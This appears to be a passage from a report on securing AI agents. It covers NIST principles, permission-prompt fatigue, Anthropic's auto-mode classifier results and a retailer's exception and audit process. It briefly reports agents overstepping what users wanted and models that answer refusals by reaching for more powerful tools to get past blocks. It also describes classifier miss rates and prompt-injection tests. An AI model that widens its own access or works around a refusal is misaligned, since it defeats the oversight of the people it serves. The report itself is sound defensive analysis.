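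The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't sell a product, but its project on agent identity aims to speed up adoption. Its cyber security centre, the NCCoE, began the project by posing questions in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In October, Booth (2026) set out ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), the principles call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, human involvement when the stakes rise, and a record of the agent's actions that it can't alter.

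NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully meet every principle, and it hasn't yet published its practical guide. It also plans sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, but *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposals on 20 October 2026. (US federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) So a company can't yet satisfy its auditors by adopting a finished NIST standard for agents.

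The governments and vendors agree that agents' access should be temporary and limited to the task, and that a human should approve serious actions. Their agreement makes this a sensible default, but it is based on expert judgement and experience with older systems, and none of them tested a whole policy. They disagree mainly about whether a company should give agents sensitive work while the controls are still developing.

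### What high approval rates show

All of this advice relies on people to approve at least some actions. Claude Code, for example, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

Neither figure proves that people approve prompts without reading them, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts. Judging reviewers requires knowing how many dangerous actions they let through.

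Anthropic measured this in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that researchers were evaluating them but not what the experiment measured. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. They compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which a classifier (a second model that judges each action) replaces most prompts.

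| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Fatigue made the testers worse: they refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even at the start, though, they missed most of the commands. Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone.

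The experiment is much stronger evidence than the approval rates, though it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own code or customers at risk. A finance manager who approves three payments a day may be far more attentive. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product and wants users to accept fewer interruptions.

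Frequent permission prompts can weaken a control by leading users to bypass them. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

A classifier also makes errors. In Anthropic's March tests, an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It also allowed 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes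 changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the same test ran without it. Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, responded cautiously, writing that he wanted to believe Anthropic had solved the problem.

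The retailer couldn't copy this classifier unchanged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the text that tools return, because that text could be used to manipulate it. On the support desk, the user's message is only "answer this ticket", so the classifier would have trouble telling whether an address in a reply belonged to the customer who wrote in.

People may judge an agent's requests better if they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that users read the plans. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns of "consent fatigue" and mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. The agent would need new approval to deviate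 from the plan.

The content of the request matters too, and OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the resource and the destination, because the name of a familiar service reveals little. An employee would probably stop on reading "send customer B's address to customer A", but would learn nothing from "use the ticket inbox". The retailer could also plant harmless test requests among the real ones and measure how many its reviewers catch.

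### USDA and CBP on constant human involvement

At a conference on 21 October 2026, US officials disagreed about how much people should be involved in the work of AI tools (MeriTalk, 2026). Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step. Citing cutbacks and limited contract support, Rojas preferred to let tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop and stressed keeping personal and law enforcement information inside agency networks.

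Rojas and Phogat may have been answering slightly different questions. Someone can be "in the loop" by approving every action, or by setting the task, reviewing the result and being able to stop the agent. Rojas objected to the first arrangement, and it isn't clear from Phogat's reported remarks which one CBP uses.

Rojas has the better argument about routine steps, because people who approve hundreds of them catch few problems. Phogat's position is stronger for actions such as releasing a law enforcement record, which are rare enough for careful review and hard to reverse. Neither approach makes broad access safe. Rojas said agents shouldn't inherit an employee's privileges, so USDA's preference for less human involvement depends on giving agents less access.

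### How a blocked task continues

Even with narrow access, the retailer's agent will sometimes need something that a rule forbids. Suppose a customer asks about a parcel ordered from a spouse's account, but the agent may open only the account of the customer who wrote in. OpenAI advises pausing such a task and requesting a decision, without silently widening access or forcing the user to bypass the control. The retailer could handle it this way:

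1. The gateway refuses the lookup. It tells the employee which rule applied, what the agent tried to do and what evidence would justify an exception.
2. The employee requests permission for the agent to read one order in the spouse's account for 15 minutes.
3. The owner of the customer records decides. The evidence has to come from outside the ticket, such as the spouse's answer to a message sent to the address on file.
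4. If the owner agrees, the authorization server issues a token for that order only, which expires automatically.
5. The agent answers the ticket. The host then clears its context, which still contains the order.
6. The gateway records the request, the decision and the reason next to the rule that caused the refusal.

When a request is refused, the employee should see a more detailed explanation than the agent. An agent given the exact rule might repeat it to a hostile customer. The agent still needs to be told that the refusal was deliberate, because models in earlier tests often responded to errors by choosing a more powerful tool. Claude Code's auto mode gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer path rather than try to get around the block, so most mistaken refusals only require another attempt. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user.

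Waiting for an owner's approval can do more harm than the exception would. If a customer reports at midnight that someone has broken into their account, it shouldn't stay open until morning. The retailer could approve this exception in advance by letting the agent freeze that customer's account, since an employee can reverse the freeze later. Refund requests can wait for the owner or go to a named deputy.

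Repeated requests help show whether a rule is right. If the owner approves 38 of 40 requests in a week to read a spouse's order, the rule is probably too strict, and an owner who approves nearly everything may soon stop reading the requests. The retailer could let couples link their accounts and allow lookups between linked accounts. If the owner refuses 38 of the 40, the rule is working, but employees may need clearer instructions, or someone may be testing the retailer's defences. Elastic least privilege, if it works, could automate some of these temporary grants of access.

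### Recording refusals before enforcing them

The retailer can find many of these problems before a rule blocks anyone. For a trial period, the gateway records which calls the new rule would have blocked but lets them through. Ordinary security software often has a similar setting, called report-only or audit mode.

This leaves the agent unprotected against whatever the rule is meant to stop. The retailer should therefore enforce its most important rules from the first day, such as those against triggering refunds and changing email addresses. It can record would-be refusals for the others while employees check a sample to see which calls the tickets really needed. The results for one week might look like this:

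| Proposed rule | Would-be refusals | Needed by the ticket, in the sample | Estimated legitimate calls blocked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open only two couriers' tracking pages | 2,100 | 90 of 100 | 1,890 | Add the other common couriers first |
| Open only this customer's records | 350 | 40 of 100 | 140 | Enforce, with exceptions for shared orders |
| Open only manuals and refund rules | 60 | 3 of 60 | 3 | Enforce |

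The second rule would block more legitimate work than the third, but the retailer has a stronger reason for it because it prevents the theft of other customers' data.

A count of would-be refusals doesn't show exactly how many tickets would fail. The count can overstate the loss, because an agent whose call was actually refused might find the answer elsewhere. It can also understate the loss if one refusal would have ended a task that went on to make 20 useful calls.

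The next stage is to enforce the rule on a small, random share of tickets and compare them with the rest. A 5% share would give the retailer 3,500 tickets in a week. If the agent normally completes 90% of tickets, that is enough to detect a drop of about 1.5 percentage points. Rare kinds of ticket need their own tests because the sample would contain too few of them.

If the fall is acceptable, the retailer can enforce the rule everywhere and keep the exception process open. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a similarly gradual approach to the agent's access and autonomy, expanding them as evaluations succeed and reducing them after failures. The retailer should decide beforehand what result would make it reverse a change, because a team that has already announced the new agent may be reluctant to withdraw it.

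### Owners, inventories and dormant agents

Someone needs the authority to decide on exceptions and trials. Microsoft recommends giving every agent a named owner and a written purpose, and reapproving the agent when its work changes materially. OpenAI suggests recording the same information in the company's inventory of agents. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend that companies regularly compare the inventory with the agents actually running, which would reveal any unregistered ones.

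Agents can also remain in place long after anyone needs them. According to Help Net Security, Arrakis Security analysed thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks in 2026. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in the previous 60 days, and 44% hadn't run in 180 days. Tal Baron, the head of Arrakis, says nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them.

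The data cover only Arrakis's own customers, who may not resemble other companies, and as a vendor Arrakis benefits from making the problem look large. Some of the agents may also have been idle because their next job was not yet due. An agent that prepares quarterly accounts, for example, would normally be idle for more than 60 days. The 180-day figure is better evidence of neglect, although it could still include agents that run once a year.

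A dormant agent can still be dangerous because it keeps its credentials and connections. Arrakis found that someone outside the company could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through a web address that didn't verify the sender. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could use it. Of all the agents analysed, 19% had non-expiring keys or tokens in their settings.

A fixed 60-day limit would remove some useful agents, so the retailer could record how often each one should run and investigate after it misses two runs. If the owner doesn't respond, the retailer can suspend the agent by switching off its triggers and blocking its credentials, and can restore it quickly if an employee complains. After a waiting period that covers at least one scheduled run, the retailer should delete the agent and cancel its tokens at every service that issued them.

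When an agent's owner leaves the company, the owner's manager should take over the agent or suspend it. Suppose the retailer built an agent to handle Christmas returns and its owner left in February. The company may want the agent again by December, but the new owner should re-approve its access because the connected systems and the automations that read its output may have changed.
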